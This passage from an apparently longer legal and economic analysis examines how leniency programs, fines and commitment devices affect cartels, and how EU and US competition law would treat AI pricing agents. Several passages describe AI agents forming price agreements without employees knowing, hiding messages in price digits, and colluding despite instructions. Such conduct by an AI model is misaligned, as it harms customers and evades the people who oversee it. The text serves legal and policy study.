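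The evidence that leniency programs work is weaker in Europe. *The Leniency Rule Revisited* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2021) cites one study that found no evidence that the EU leniency program worked and another that found at least a small improvement in detection.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels, and most have found fewer cartels and lower prices with leniency. However, in most of these experiments the players first voted on whether to communicate, and a unanimous yes counted as a cartel, whatever they then discussed. Andres and colleagues let three sellers chat freely before setting prices and had a fourth player act as the authority. In each round, this player had a 10 percent chance of getting to read the chat and decide on fines. A seller could also trigger an inspection by reporting.

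Leniency made no significant difference. Cartels were active 34 percent of the time with leniency and 32 percent without it, after weighting by severity. Average prices were 6.59 with leniency and 6.70 without it, where competition would have produced 3 and full collusion 9. Sellers reported 10 of 44 cartels with leniency and 4 of 32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result warrants caution about leniency but doesn't show that it is useless. With only 50 groups of players, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Fines also never exceeded the profit a seller had made from the cartel since the last inspection, so immunity from them was worth fairly little.

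### How large the fine must be

The five-seller market shows how leniency depends on cheating. Suppose the sellers have no commitment device and a discount factor of 0.9. In each period, there is a 5 percent chance that the authority uncovers the cartel on its own. Each seller then pays a fine *F*, and they compete from then on. The value of staying in the cartel, *V*, is this period's profit, minus the expected fine, plus the value of continuing if the cartel survives:

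*V* = 20 − 0.05*F* + 0.9 × 0.95 × *V*

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = (20 − 0.05*F*) / 0.145

With no fine, staying in is worth about 138. A seller that undercuts the others takes almost 100 now and nothing later, so it prefers to stay. A fine makes staying less attractive:

- Without leniency, a seller that undercuts still has a 5 percent chance of a fine in that period, so it earns 100 − 0.05*F*. This is more than *V* if the fine is above about 129.
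- With leniency, the seller undercuts the others and reports them in the same period. It keeps the 100 and pays no fine. This is more than *V* if the fine is above 110.
- If a device blocks undercutting, the seller can still report, but it earns only its usual 20 in that period. This is more than *V* only if the fine is above 342.

In Andres and colleagues' theoretical model, sellers also combine cheating with reporting, because a seller that is going to break up the cartel anyway does best by taking the other members' customers and getting immunity at the same time. When the commitment device prevents cheating, a seller that reports gives up all its later cartel profits and gains only its escape from future fines.

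The table shows the fine needed at different detection rates. The last column shows the fine at which the cartel is no longer worth joining, even if nobody can cheat or report:

| Chance of detection per period | Undercutting pays, no leniency | Undercutting and reporting pays | Reporting alone pays | Cartel not worth joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,021 | 910 | 1,782 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 465 | 410 | 882 | 1,000 |
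| 5% | 129 | 110 | 342 | 400 |
| 10% | 12 | 10 | 162 | 200 |

If each period lasts a year, the last two rows are probably the most realistic. Andres and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU detected at least 10 percent of cartels a year between 1985 and 2009. That estimate probably includes cartels that members reported, so the authority's own detection rate may have been lower.

A fine of 342 is about 17 periods of one seller's cartel profit, but US law could allow it. Chassang and Ortner note that the law permits a fine of up to twice what the conspirators gained, if that is more than $100 million. If the amounts in the example are in millions of dollars, the five sellers together gain 100 per period, so the maximum fine would reach 400 after two periods. Courts may impose much lower fines.

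### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the fine is the same however long the cartel has lasted, and that the authority convicts every cartel it finds or hears about. It also assumes that a seller that undercuts without reporting cannot be fined in later periods.

Under these assumptions, leniency lowers the necessary fine by only about 15 percent, from 129 to 110 without the device and from 400 to 342 with it. The device weakens deterrence mostly by preventing cheating of any kind.

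Leniency matters far more if sellers remain liable for a cartel after it ends. Suppose the authority is just as likely to uncover a past cartel as a current one. A seller that quietly undercuts the cartel then faces the same expected fine as one that stays, so undercutting never pays, and without leniency the cartel is stable up to a fine of 400. Leniency also lets a seller escape liability for past collusion, which lowers the fine needed to break the cartel to 110. The commitment device raises it to 342, undoing four fifths of that reduction.

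The calculation leaves out the sellers' fear of one another. In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, that fear was enough to deter cartels even when the authority posed no risk, a case in which the calculation predicts no effect. One way to include fear is to count a partner's possible confession as extra detection risk. A seller that sees a 5 percent chance of a partner confessing, on top of the authority's 5 percent, is roughly in the 10 percent row, where a fine of 162 is enough even with the device. A device that blocks price cuts still lets a partner confess, but it removes the main reason to do so, so members would probably be less afraid.

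Damages claims help the cartel by discouraging its members from reporting it. If a seller that reports has to pay its customers 20, reporting earns it nothing once the device blocks undercutting. Leniency then adds no deterrence, because a seller would report only if the cartel wasn't worth joining.

### A bond that punishes reporting

Members could try to discourage reporting by posting bonds that they all forfeit if a case against the cartel becomes public. With the device in place, a bond of 20 per seller cancels the 20 a seller earns in the period when it reports. The sellers also lose their bonds if the authority finds the cartel without a report, which makes the cartel slightly less valuable. Together, these effects raise the necessary fine from 342 to 380.

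A larger bond can keep members silent but make the cartel easier to deter than if they had posted no bond. With a bond of 100, the cartel is no longer worth joining once the fine exceeds 300, because every member stands to lose the bond as well as pay the fine.

Confidential reporting weakens the bond but does not necessarily defeat it. An authority can keep an application secret while it investigates, but a case usually becomes public when it ends in a fine. A&O Shearman's *Antitrust Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average investigation lengths of 639 to 1,414 days, depending on the year and the type of case. If each period is a year and the case becomes public after three, losing a bond of 20 at that point deters a seller from reporting about as much as losing 15 immediately. The members could offset the delay by posting 27 instead.

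The bond would not deter a seller from reporting if the case stayed secret until the sellers got their deposits back. An authority could also promise to reimburse the lost bond of the first seller to report. That would cost 20, much less than the fines the other four would pay.

### Visible to members, hidden from outsiders

The device might affect the chance of detection as well as what members can gain. Schrepel argues that blockchains have a "visibility effect" for cartel members, who can watch one another's conduct more closely, and an "opacity effect" for outsiders, who may not know who made a transaction or why. Members who are less afraid of detection have less reason to rush to confess. A member with access to only part of the shared record may also have too little evidence to earn immunity.

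Schrepel therefore expects more cartels, higher cartel profits and fewer leniency applications. Cartels would not necessarily last longer, because smart contracts could also help members leave quickly.

If Schrepel is right, opacity could matter more than the binding promises. In the example, blocking undercutting raises the necessary fine from 110 to 342. If sellers could still undercut but the chance of detection fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the necessary fine would be 910. With both changes, it would be 1,782. The actual fall in detection is unknown, and Schrepel wrote in 2019 that nobody had measured how common such cartels were.

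Schrepel is not especially worried about losing leniency applications, because smart contracts and leniency can both end cartels. This is unconvincing because a cartel that quietly dissolves keeps its profits and pays no fine, so its members have little reason not to form another. Schrepel also acknowledges that some European damages claims depend on an authority's decision against the cartel, and these would disappear.

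In a companion article, Schrepel describes smart contracts as turning collusion from a non-cooperative game, in which players can't make binding agreements, into a cooperative game, in which they can. This describes pricing well. But a contract that binds the sellers' prices doesn't stop them from reporting the cartel, so reporting remains a non-cooperative game unless the contract punishes that too.

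### Rigging an auction with deposits

A cartel may be able to enforce its agreement without putting any prices on a blockchain. Matsushima (2019), in *Blockchain Disables Real-World Governance*, analyzes a scheme in which members deposit money and later divide it according to what happened in the market. The blockchain releases the money only if they all sign. Without a blockchain, they would need a trustee to hold the deposits, and a respectable trustee might refuse to help with something illegal. Economists had already identified reputation in a long relationship and a member's word of honor as ways to hold a cartel together without a court. Matsushima considers the blockchain a third way, and a more serious threat.

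The main example is a first-price auction, where bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Economists have considered this format hard to rig, because a member of a bidding ring can secretly outbid the others. Suppose five bidders each value an item at 100, and the seller will accept no less than 50. If they compete, the winner pays 100.

Now suppose they agree to bid 50, and the winner must pay 10 to each of the other four. The winner makes 100 − 50 − 40 = 10, the same as each loser. A bidder that cheats by bidding 51 wins but makes only 9, so it would rather lose. Keeping the bids secret doesn't help the seller, because the payments depend only on who won.

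The seller's remaining protection is its minimum price, and Matsushima notes that the auction now works much like a sale at a fixed price of 50. Matsushima finds a better remedy in workplaces, where employees whose bonuses depend on their rank could agree to share the bonuses and stop making an effort. If the employer can instead measure each person's work and pay for it separately, employees gain nothing by colluding.

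The auction calculation leaves out fines and leniency. A losing bidder could collect its 10 and then report the ring, although it would give up its share of any later auctions.

### Code as evidence

The records that let cartel members check on one another could also help convict them. Price-fixing cases often depend on inferences from meetings and vague messages, but a program that blocks any price below 20, together with proof that five competitors installed it, shows exactly what they agreed and when. Each seller needed that proof before it could rely on the others, so any of the five might be able to give it to investigators.

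Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *Antitrust and Costless Verification*, agree that a shared ledger could make evidence easier to collect. But extracting electronic records for a court is often expensive, and an authority may be unable to read encrypted ones. If a closed group controls the ledger, the main participants could also rewrite it.

These limits are real, but hiding the evidence also creates problems for the cartel. A member that sees only part of the record has less to give an authority but also less assurance that the others are keeping their promises. If the members can rewrite the record together, they have to trust one another not to misuse that power.

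Catalini and Tucker also worry that an authority may find nobody to hold responsible for a decentralized system. This problem is serious when thousands of anonymous participants run a network, but much less so for five sellers, whose customers know who they are.

### High prices remain visible

No commitment device can hide high prices from buyers. Schrepel concedes this, quoting Richard Posner's remark that "economically significant collusion should leave some visible traces".

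Authorities can look for those traces with statistical screens, which search market data for signs that firms aren't competing. Chassang and Ortner describe tests based on whether a firm passes up profitable opportunities. Each of the five sellers, for example, passes up a profit of 99 by not cutting its price to 19. If an authority can estimate demand and costs well enough to see this, it can conclude that the seller isn't competing. Software that prevents the price cut doesn't help the seller pass the test, because the seller still gives up the profit.

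Chassang and Ortner favor "safe" tests, which competing firms will almost certainly pass given enough data, whatever their market is like. According to the research they review, safe tests don't create new opportunities to collude, even when cartels adapt to avoid detection. Less careful screens could, because a cartel might use the threat of an investigation to make its members comply.

A failed test doesn't prove collusion, because a firm may just price badly, as Lee's GPT agents did. Chassang and Ortner accept that statistical evidence usually isn't enough to win a case, but say it might persuade a judge to let investigators see a company's documents. An authority could also reveal some of its findings to encourage cartel members to apply for leniency.

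Screens could be especially useful against a cartel whose members can't cheat. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 5 to 10 percent cuts the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile from 342 to 162. The fine needed would fall just as much if the sellers only believed that the chance had risen this much.

### People the device does not bind

Customers can complain whether or not the sellers can cheat, but they may not recognize a cartel, particularly if prices have been high for as long as they can remember. According to A&O Shearman, complaints started 32 percent of antitrust enforcement actions in 2025. Authorities started 25 percent on their own initiative, leniency applicants 11 percent and whistleblowers 3 percent. The origin of the other 29 percent is unknown. These figures seem to cover all kinds of antitrust cases, so leniency's share of cartel cases is probably higher.

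Employees can also report cartels, and the United States now pays them for it. The first award was $1 million, for information that led to a $3.28 million fine for rigging bids in online used-car auctions. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official described a "frenzy" of new reports since the program began. An employee's reward doesn't depend on whether the company can undercut its rivals, so blocking price cuts doesn't reduce it. A company that knows its employees may report also has more reason to report first.

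AI agents could weaken this protection if they reach agreements without any employee knowing. A shared price block is harder to hide from employees, since someone at each company would normally have to approve or install it. If agents negotiate and sign contracts on their own, there might be no employee who could report the agreement, though the agents might be willing to report it.

The device also binds nobody until all five sellers have installed it. Before then, someone has to propose the arrangement and a price, and any seller that receives the proposal could report it. Leniency gives that seller little reason to do so, because it hasn't joined a cartel and faces no fine. A reward could work better. At a fine of 342, joining is worth 20 to a seller, so a reward of more than 20 would make reporting the better choice. But the US program pays individuals for information that leads to a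 fine, and a proposal that nobody accepted might not lead to one.

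## The European test: concerted practice between firms whose agents read each other's code

Five sellers that sign up to a minimum price of 20 have an agreement, and Article 101 forbids it whether a court, a bond or software enforces it. AI agents that never explicitly agree to anything are harder to judge. Two agents might read each other's code, work out that neither will undercut the other, and both charge 20.

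Article 101 can cover such conduct as a concerted practice, meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that the prohibition can apply to any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU, and that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

### The duty to act independently

Between 1964 and 1967, Europe's main dye producers raised their prices three times, by uniform percentages and at almost the same time. The European Commission fined ten of them. Bayer argued that, in a market with few large sellers, each firm had independently decided to follow the others. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Bayer v Commission* (1972), one of several parallel judgments known as *Dyestuffs*.

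A firm that raises its price alone takes a risk, because its rivals may keep their prices low and win its customers. The dye producers had removed much of this risk. The firms that led the second and third increases announced them weeks ahead, so the others could respond before they took effect. In August 1967, for example, Geigy told its competitors at a meeting in Basel that it intended to charge 8 percent more from October. When the Italian producer ACNA refused to raise its prices in Italy, the others didn't raise theirs there either.

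The Court did not believe that the firms could have acted spontaneously at the same time, for the same products, in national markets with different price levels. It concluded that they had knowingly replaced the risks of competition with practical cooperation, which is still the definition of a concerted practice.

In *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 case about sugar producers, the European Court of Justice linked this definition to each firm's duty to decide independently how to act in the market. Under *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), this duty still allows a firm to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do. But the firm may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their conduct or discloses its own plans, if the aim or result is to distort normal competition.

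### When matching prices prove nothing

Wood pulp producers announced their prices every quarter in advance, and for long periods many of them announced identical prices. The Commission fined 36 companies and associations. In *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually called *Wood Pulp II*, the European Court of Justice held that announcing prices to customers was not an infringement in itself, because a producer that announced its price still could not be sure what the others would do.

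The Commission also argued that the matching prices proved earlier, secret coordination. The Court replied that parallel conduct proves coordination only if nothing else could plausibly explain it. Two experts appointed by the Court found another explanation. Paper makers had asked for the announcements because pulp made up 50 to 75 percent of their costs, and they treated the announced price as a ceiling from which they could bargain down. They also told their suppliers what other suppliers were charging, so news of a price spread within days or hours. The Court therefore rejected the Commission's case on parallel prices.

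Advance announcements therefore led to opposite results in the two cases. The pulp producers' announcements were useful to customers, and market conditions could explain the matching prices. The dye producers had met to discuss a price increase, and the Court found no believable innocent explanation for their conduct.

### One meeting is enough

In June 2001, representatives of the Dutch mobile phone operators met and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. Only five operators had their own networks, and no licences were available for a sixth. The operators later argued that a single meeting could not amount to a concerted practice.

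The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile* that an exchange of information has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a change that a competitor plans to make. An authority that shows this doesn't need to prove that prices rose. It did not matter that the mobile operators had discussed dealers' commissions rather than customer prices.

The judgment also restates the elements of a concerted practice from *Hüls*, a 1999 case. Firms must concert with one another, they must act on the market, and the concerting must cause that conduct. Concerting involves some contact between the firms and a meeting of minds, although a firm can accept a plan without saying so.

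Under *Hüls* and *Anic*, both decided in 1999, courts presume that firms that concert with each other and stay in the market use what they have learned about their competitors, unless the firms prove otherwise. Without this presumption, causation would be hard to prove because an authority would have to show what was in a manager's mind. *T-Mobile* applies the presumption even after a single meeting.

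### A discount cap in a shared system

The closest precedent for AI agents comes from Lithuania, where many travel agencies sold trips through a booking system run by the company Eturas. In August 2009, the system's administrator used its internal mail to announce that online discounts would be capped at 3 percent from 2 p.m. that day. The system then reduced larger discounts automatically, though agencies could still exceed the cap by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian authority found that 30 agencies had broken the law, and fined all but the one that had reported the arrangement. Some of the agencies said they had never read the message.

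In the 2016 judgment, which EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces, the outcome depends on what each agency knew. If an agency knew about the message, a court could presume that it had taken part, even if it never replied. If the agency did not know, a court needed evidence beyond the cap in the software to find that it had tacitly agreed. A court could not infer that an agency knew about the message just because the administrator had sent it. The court needed other evidence as well, and had to give the agency a fair chance to show, for example, that it had not opened the message in time.

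An agency that knew about the cap could still avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from the plan, reporting it to the authorities, or showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3 percent. Wolters Kluwer considers the last option significant because the Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judgment, had thought that giving such discounts would not be enough.

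### Four ways AI agents might coordinate

None of these judgments involved AI agents, so applying them to agents takes some prediction. The table shows how the elements would probably apply to four arrangements:

| | Contact | Meeting of minds | Conduct on the market | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents negotiate a price floor | Yes | Yes | Yes, once they sell | Presumed |
| Agents show each other their code and price conditionally | Yes | Probable | Yes, once they sell | Written in the code |
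| A firm publishes its pricing code to everyone | Contestable | Contestable | Yes | Contestable |
| Agents only observe prices | No | No | Yes | Nothing to link |

Agents that negotiate a price floor would give a competition authority its easiest case. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) dealt with a similar case in 2016, in which two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). People made that agreement, whereas AI agents might make one without being asked to. The firms could then hardly dispute what their agents had done, so they would dispute whether they were responsible for it. They also could not defend themselves by saying they had made no sales yet, because *Wood Pulp II* confirms that an agreement can be illegal before anyone carries it out.

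Agents that only observe prices are at the other extreme. Under *Wood Pulp II*, an authority would have to show that coordination was the only plausible explanation for their matching prices. This becomes harder as evidence grows that AI agents collude tacitly. In Lee's experiments, Gemini and Claude sellers kept prices high without communicating, so a firm accused of a secret agreement could answer that its agent had behaved as such agents do.

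A firm that publishes its pricing code would also rely on *Wood Pulp II*, since both customers and competitors can read the code. But the pulp producers were free to charge less than they had announced. If a firm proves that it is bound to run the published code, its competitors know exactly how it will respond. The firm still doesn't know what they will do, which is the main reason to treat publication by one firm as lawful. If its competitors then publish matching programs, each firm knows how the others will respond, and the arrangement looks more like *Dyestuffs*.

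The code's contents should matter too. A formula that ties the price to the cost of raw materials could help customers plan, as the pulp announcements did. Customers have much less use for a line that sets out how the firm will punish a competitor's price cut. Addleshaw Goddard raises the further question of whether information counts as public if AI agents can access it but people can't.

### Does reading code remove uncertainty?

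Suppose two sellers' agents exchange programs, and each program charges 20 if the other will do the same and 10 otherwise. Each seller now knows the price, when it will take effect and what will happen if the other departs from it. These are the timing, extent and details that concerned the Court in *T-Mobile*. The Dutch operators could still have changed their minds after their meeting, but these sellers can't if attestation shows which programs are running and neither can replace its own unnoticed. Neither seller risks being the only one charging 20, so the exchange removes the risk of raising a price more completely than the dye producers' announcements did.

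The sellers might reply that each was only adapting intelligently to the other's likely conduct. That would be a good defence if each agent had learned how the other behaved by watching the market. But here each seller gave the other its plans, and the duty of independence rules out that kind of contact.

The sellers have a better argument that there was no meeting of minds. Each wrote its own program, and neither asked the other for anything. But a program that charges 20 only after checking that the other will do the same works much like an offer, which the other program accepts by passing the check. A court would probably infer a common plan if the sellers exchanged their pricing code for no other apparent reason. The inference would be weaker if they had exchanged code to verify delivery terms and the file happened to include a pricing rule.

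Partial disclosure might not protect the firms. *T-Mobile* also covers exchanges that reduce uncertainty without removing it, if they restrict competition as a result. Duclaux and colleagues' toy programs sometimes cooperated with only partial information about each other, which suggests that agents may not need full information. It also wouldn't help the firms to keep their code secret and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an agent will never charge less than 20, because the competitor would still learn the one fact a cartel needs, the agent's minimum price.

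Exchanging a neural network is less clear-cut because nobody can read a price from its weights, but a competitor with a working copy could feed it different prices and record the responses. Learning only which company built the model would reveal much less, and many firms will use the same few models anyway.

Even code that always undercuts may be risky to disclose, because it can discourage a slower competitor from cutting its price, as in Brown and MacKay's model. A court would have to consider both what the code does and how competitors are likely to respond to it.

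### Distancing a firm from what its agent received

The travel agencies in *Eturas* could say that they hadn't opened the administrator's message, but an AI agent may read every message within seconds and log the time. *Eturas* doesn't settle whether the firm then knows what its agent has read. If courts treat the agent like an employee, the firm may count as aware almost at once. If they require a person to know, firms will have a reason not to look at their agents' logs. Courts could limit this problem by inferring knowledge from other evidence, such as an alert to a manager or a manager's approval of a sudden price rise.

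A firm that wants to distance itself must normally make this clear to the other participants. Heinemann and Gebicka explain that the others must understand it that way. The Court relaxed this in *Eturas*, where an objection to the administrator could be enough because an agency could not know who else had received the message. Firms whose agents exchange code directly can identify each other, so a firm would probably have to object to the other firm directly. It could program its agent to do this automatically whenever a competitor's agent offers information about future prices.

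An objection doesn't erase what the agent has read, though, and the firm may still have to show that the information didn't affect its prices. Unlike with a human manager, the firm could test this by running a copy of the agent on the same market data without the competitor's message and comparing the prices. Similar prices would support its defence. The comparison would be less reliable over longer periods, because the competitor's later prices may have been responses to the exchange.

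A commitment device removes one of the defences in *Eturas*. The agencies could exceed the cap with some extra work, so an agency that regularly did so could prove its independence. A seller whose software blocks every price below 20 can't produce such evidence unless it first leaves the arrangement, and it might forfeit a bond by leaving. A court may have little sympathy for a firm that agreed to the bond. Some agencies in *Eturas* argued that they had kept using the booking system because there was no other, and the Court did not include this among its examples of a defence.

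### Whose conduct is it?

Article 101 applies to undertakings, which EU competition law treats as single economic units, according to the law firm Noerr. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2016) reports that a firm is liable for its employees' conduct even when they act against its instructions. An AI agent that a firm runs for itself has no separate business, so the simplest view is that the agent's conduct is the firm's own.

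On that view, telling an agent not to collude is no defence if it colludes anyway. A weaker rule would let firms escape liability by adding an instruction that might not work. The small model in Riemer and colleagues' experiments charged more after being told to avoid collusion.

Many firms will instead rent agents from outside companies that may also serve their competitors. The Court considered a human version of this problem in *VM Remonts*, a 2016 case about bids to supply food to schools in Latvia. One bidder's lawyers passed the work to a subcontractor that was also preparing bids for two competitors. The subcontractor used the first bid to set the second 5 percent lower, then set the third 5 percent below the second. The first bidder did not know about this.

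The Advocate General had proposed presuming that the client was liable unless it could show otherwise. According to Global Compliance News (2016), the Court adopted a narrower test, under which a firm is liable for an independent service provider only if one of these conditions holds:

- The provider was in fact acting under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and intended to contribute to them by its own conduct.
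- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

The law firm Bristows explains that the control condition covers a provider with so little autonomy that its independence disguises an employment relationship. A rented agent seems to meet this condition if it follows the client's goals and the client can switch it off at any time. The condition fits less well if the outside provider decides how the agent sets prices and the client can't change this.

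In that case the firm's liability may depend on what it could have foreseen. This part of the test is vague, and the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells finds it unsatisfactory, but it is becoming easier to meet for AI agents. After Anthropic's price game, a firm that tells its agent to maximize profit and gives it a private channel to competitors' agents would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a price floor. A firm that checks its agent's prices and doesn't let the agent contact competitors would have a much stronger defence.

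The outside company may also be liable. The Lithuanian authority found that Eturas had infringed Article 101 by facilitating the cap, although it didn't compete with the travel agencies.

### What authorities and lawyers expect

Addleshaw Goddard published its analysis after a February 2026 post on Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, urged agents to stop building tools and start building cartels. The post drew hundreds of comments. The proposed cartel would have traded upvotes and launched a digital token, which is very different from fixing the price of a product. Addleshaw Goddard still thinks that the people in charge of such agents could be liable for failing to install safeguards. Such liability would be new but would fit the existing case law on exchanges of information.

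The firm sees little difficulty where people use agents to carry out a cartel, or where competitors knowingly leave their pricing to the same tool. It is much less confident about agents that respond to competitors' prices on their own firm's instructions, or that learn to collude without communicating. The CMA was more doubtful in a 2021 paper, calling it "as yet unclear" whether authorities could object even to some arrangements built around a shared tool if the firms had no direct contact or meeting of minds. *Eturas* resolves part of this doubt, but only for firms that know what the tool is doing.

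By February 2026 the French competition authority had opened a consultation on conversational agents, and the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had asked for views on agentic AI. Addleshaw Goddard suggests that authorities may need other forms of regulation for agents that raise prices independently. Extending "concerted practice" to cover such conduct would be difficult, because the Court has always left firms free to watch their competitors and respond.

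## The American test: agreement, shared software and the new statutes

American law has no separate category for concerted practices, so every case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. Lawsuits over pricing software have therefore mostly been about what counts as evidence of an agreement.

### What counts as an agreement

In 1934 the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients. The letter demanded that they stop cheaper cinemas from showing their major films for less than 25 cents or in double features. The distributors imposed these limits in several cities, though nobody could show that they had discussed the limits with one another. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same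 proposal, and each risked losing business if it acted alone. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew they had been invited to act together and then took part.

The Court set a limit in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), holding that parallel conduct can be evidence of an agreement but is not itself an agreement. A suburban cinema in Baltimore had asked the major distributors for new releases, and all of them refused. But each could explain its refusal by pointing to the bigger audiences at downtown cinemas.

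Monsanto, a maker of herbicides, cut off a discount distributor after other distributors complained about its prices. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that complaints followed by a cutoff did not prove a price agreement. The distributor needed evidence that tended to exclude independent action and showed "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The distributor won because Monsanto had also pressed other discounters to charge its suggested prices, and at least one had given in.

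*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to start a case alleging an agreement between competitors. Customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and the customers offered no facts that made an agreement plausible. Plaintiffs usually need such facts before they can demand a defendant's internal records, which is a serious obstacle when the best evidence is private code.

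Courts look for "plus factors" that turn parallel conduct into evidence of agreement. Common ones are a motive to conspire, conduct that would hurt a firm unless its competitors did the same, and signs of communication. Harrington (2018) argues in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that signs of communication matter far more than the other factors, because courts rarely find a conspiracy without them.

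Competitors can communicate through their bids or prices. In spectrum auctions in the 1990s, the bidder Omnipoint ended some of its bids with three digits that identified a different license. Rivals could read this as an offer not to compete for the linked licenses. The digits added at most $999 to bids that often exceeded $2 million. AI agents could similarly hide messages in the last digits of their prices.

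### Two programs that each check the other

Suppose two sellers exchange programs like FairBot, each of which charges 20 only if it can prove that the other will too. Is this a conscious commitment to a common scheme?

A plaintiff could argue that each seller accepted the other's offer by its conduct. Judge Posner suggested in a 2002 case about corn syrup that a firm makes an offer when it raises its price in the hope that others will follow, and that they accept by raising theirs. Posner conceded that courts generally required actual communication, and Harrington reports that he later retracted the theory. But the two sellers have exchanged much more than prices. Each has shown the other its terms and charges 20 only because the terms match. This closely resembles *Interstate Circuit*, in which the distributors knew about the invitation and went along with it.

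The sellers could reply that neither acted against its own interest. A film distributor that imposed the limits alone would have lost business, whereas a seller that adopts the conditional program risks nothing, since the program charges 10 if the other seller doesn't match. A plaintiff could then point to the disclosure instead of the price, because a firm that intends to compete has little reason to show a competitor how it will set its prices.

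An agreement under Section 1 can be tacit and doesn't have to be a valid contract. This weakens another argument the sellers could make, that neither program accepted anything because each proved a fact about the other's fixed code and neither went first. They could compare the programs to two identical offers that cross in the mail, which traditionally don't form a contract.

The sellers' best argument is that there was no meeting of human minds. If each seller's AI agent wrote the program on its own, and no manager knew about the rule, it is hard to say who was conscious of the scheme. But a court would probably find an agreement if managers chose the programs and knew that the competitor would read them.

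If a firm publishes such a program and no competitor responds, the firm hasn't agreed with anyone. The Federal Trade Commission could still act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. It has used Section 5 against firms that invited competitors to fix prices, such as U-Haul in 2010, whether or not the competitors accepted. But violating Section 5 is not a crime, and customers can't sue under it.

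### Hotels that used the same software

Courts have not yet decided a case about programs that read each other. The closest American cases involve competitors that get their prices from the same software company.

Hotel operators on the Las Vegas Strip adopted software now owned by Cendyn at various times between 2004 and about 2014. It recommended room prices at least daily, and Cendyn advertised that users accepted 90 percent of its recommendations. Hotels could let it set prices automatically but could override it. Guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. On appeal they dropped this claim and argued that the hotels' separate licenses, taken together, had raised prices.

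The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). It reasoned that competitors can buy advice from the same source, as they might hire the same market researcher, and still want to take each other's customers. The licenses didn't restrain competition for hotel rooms, so the court didn't need to apply the rule of reason, under which judges weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*.

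The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger enforcement, had asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the decision would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. The decision is narrower than that. The judges wrote that the result might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and they left open whether a firm restrains trade by letting an outside company make binding pricing decisions for it. They had no doubt that hotels would break the law by agreeing with one another to follow the software.

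*Gibson* would therefore be of little use in defending the five sellers' price block. The block takes effect only when all five have installed it, so none of them could say that it had bought the block independently. The Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson* also remained free to charge less than the software recommended, a freedom the sellers would not have.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, reinstated a lawsuit by guests of six Atlantic City casino-hotels that had also used Cendyn's software. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decision, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, as the first by a federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim proceed. The trial judge had dismissed the case after finding no claim that the hotels' private data went into a common dataset. According to Holland & Knight (2026),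 the appeals court understood the guests to allege that the software processed each hotel's private data along with its competitors'. The court also found it plausible that the casinos had acted in ways they otherwise would not have, according to Mealey's *3rd Circuit Reinstates Atlantic City Hotel AI Pricing Suit* (2026). The guests still have to prove their case.

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the Supreme Court might now resolve a conflict between the two courts. But the conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the Las Vegas guests had given up their claim that the hotels agreed with one another and never claimed that Cendyn pooled private data.

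The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group, argues in its *Amicus Brief* that courts should ask whether competitors have centralized their decisions, and that plaintiffs shouldn't have to show pooled data. This is the better test for commitment devices, because five sellers can install a price block without giving one another any sales figures, and a test based on pooled data could miss it.

### Rents set by software

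RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. Starting in late 2022, renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, claiming that it used landlords' private data to help them compete less and charge more. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months.

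RealPage agreed to settle the government's case in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. Real Estate News (2025) reports that the company would stop using competitors' private information to set rents, and would remove or redesign features that limit price decreases. The second promise is especially relevant to commitment devices because the five sellers' software blocks price decreases. Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* explains that a monitor would oversee RealPage, which must also help the government pursue landlords.

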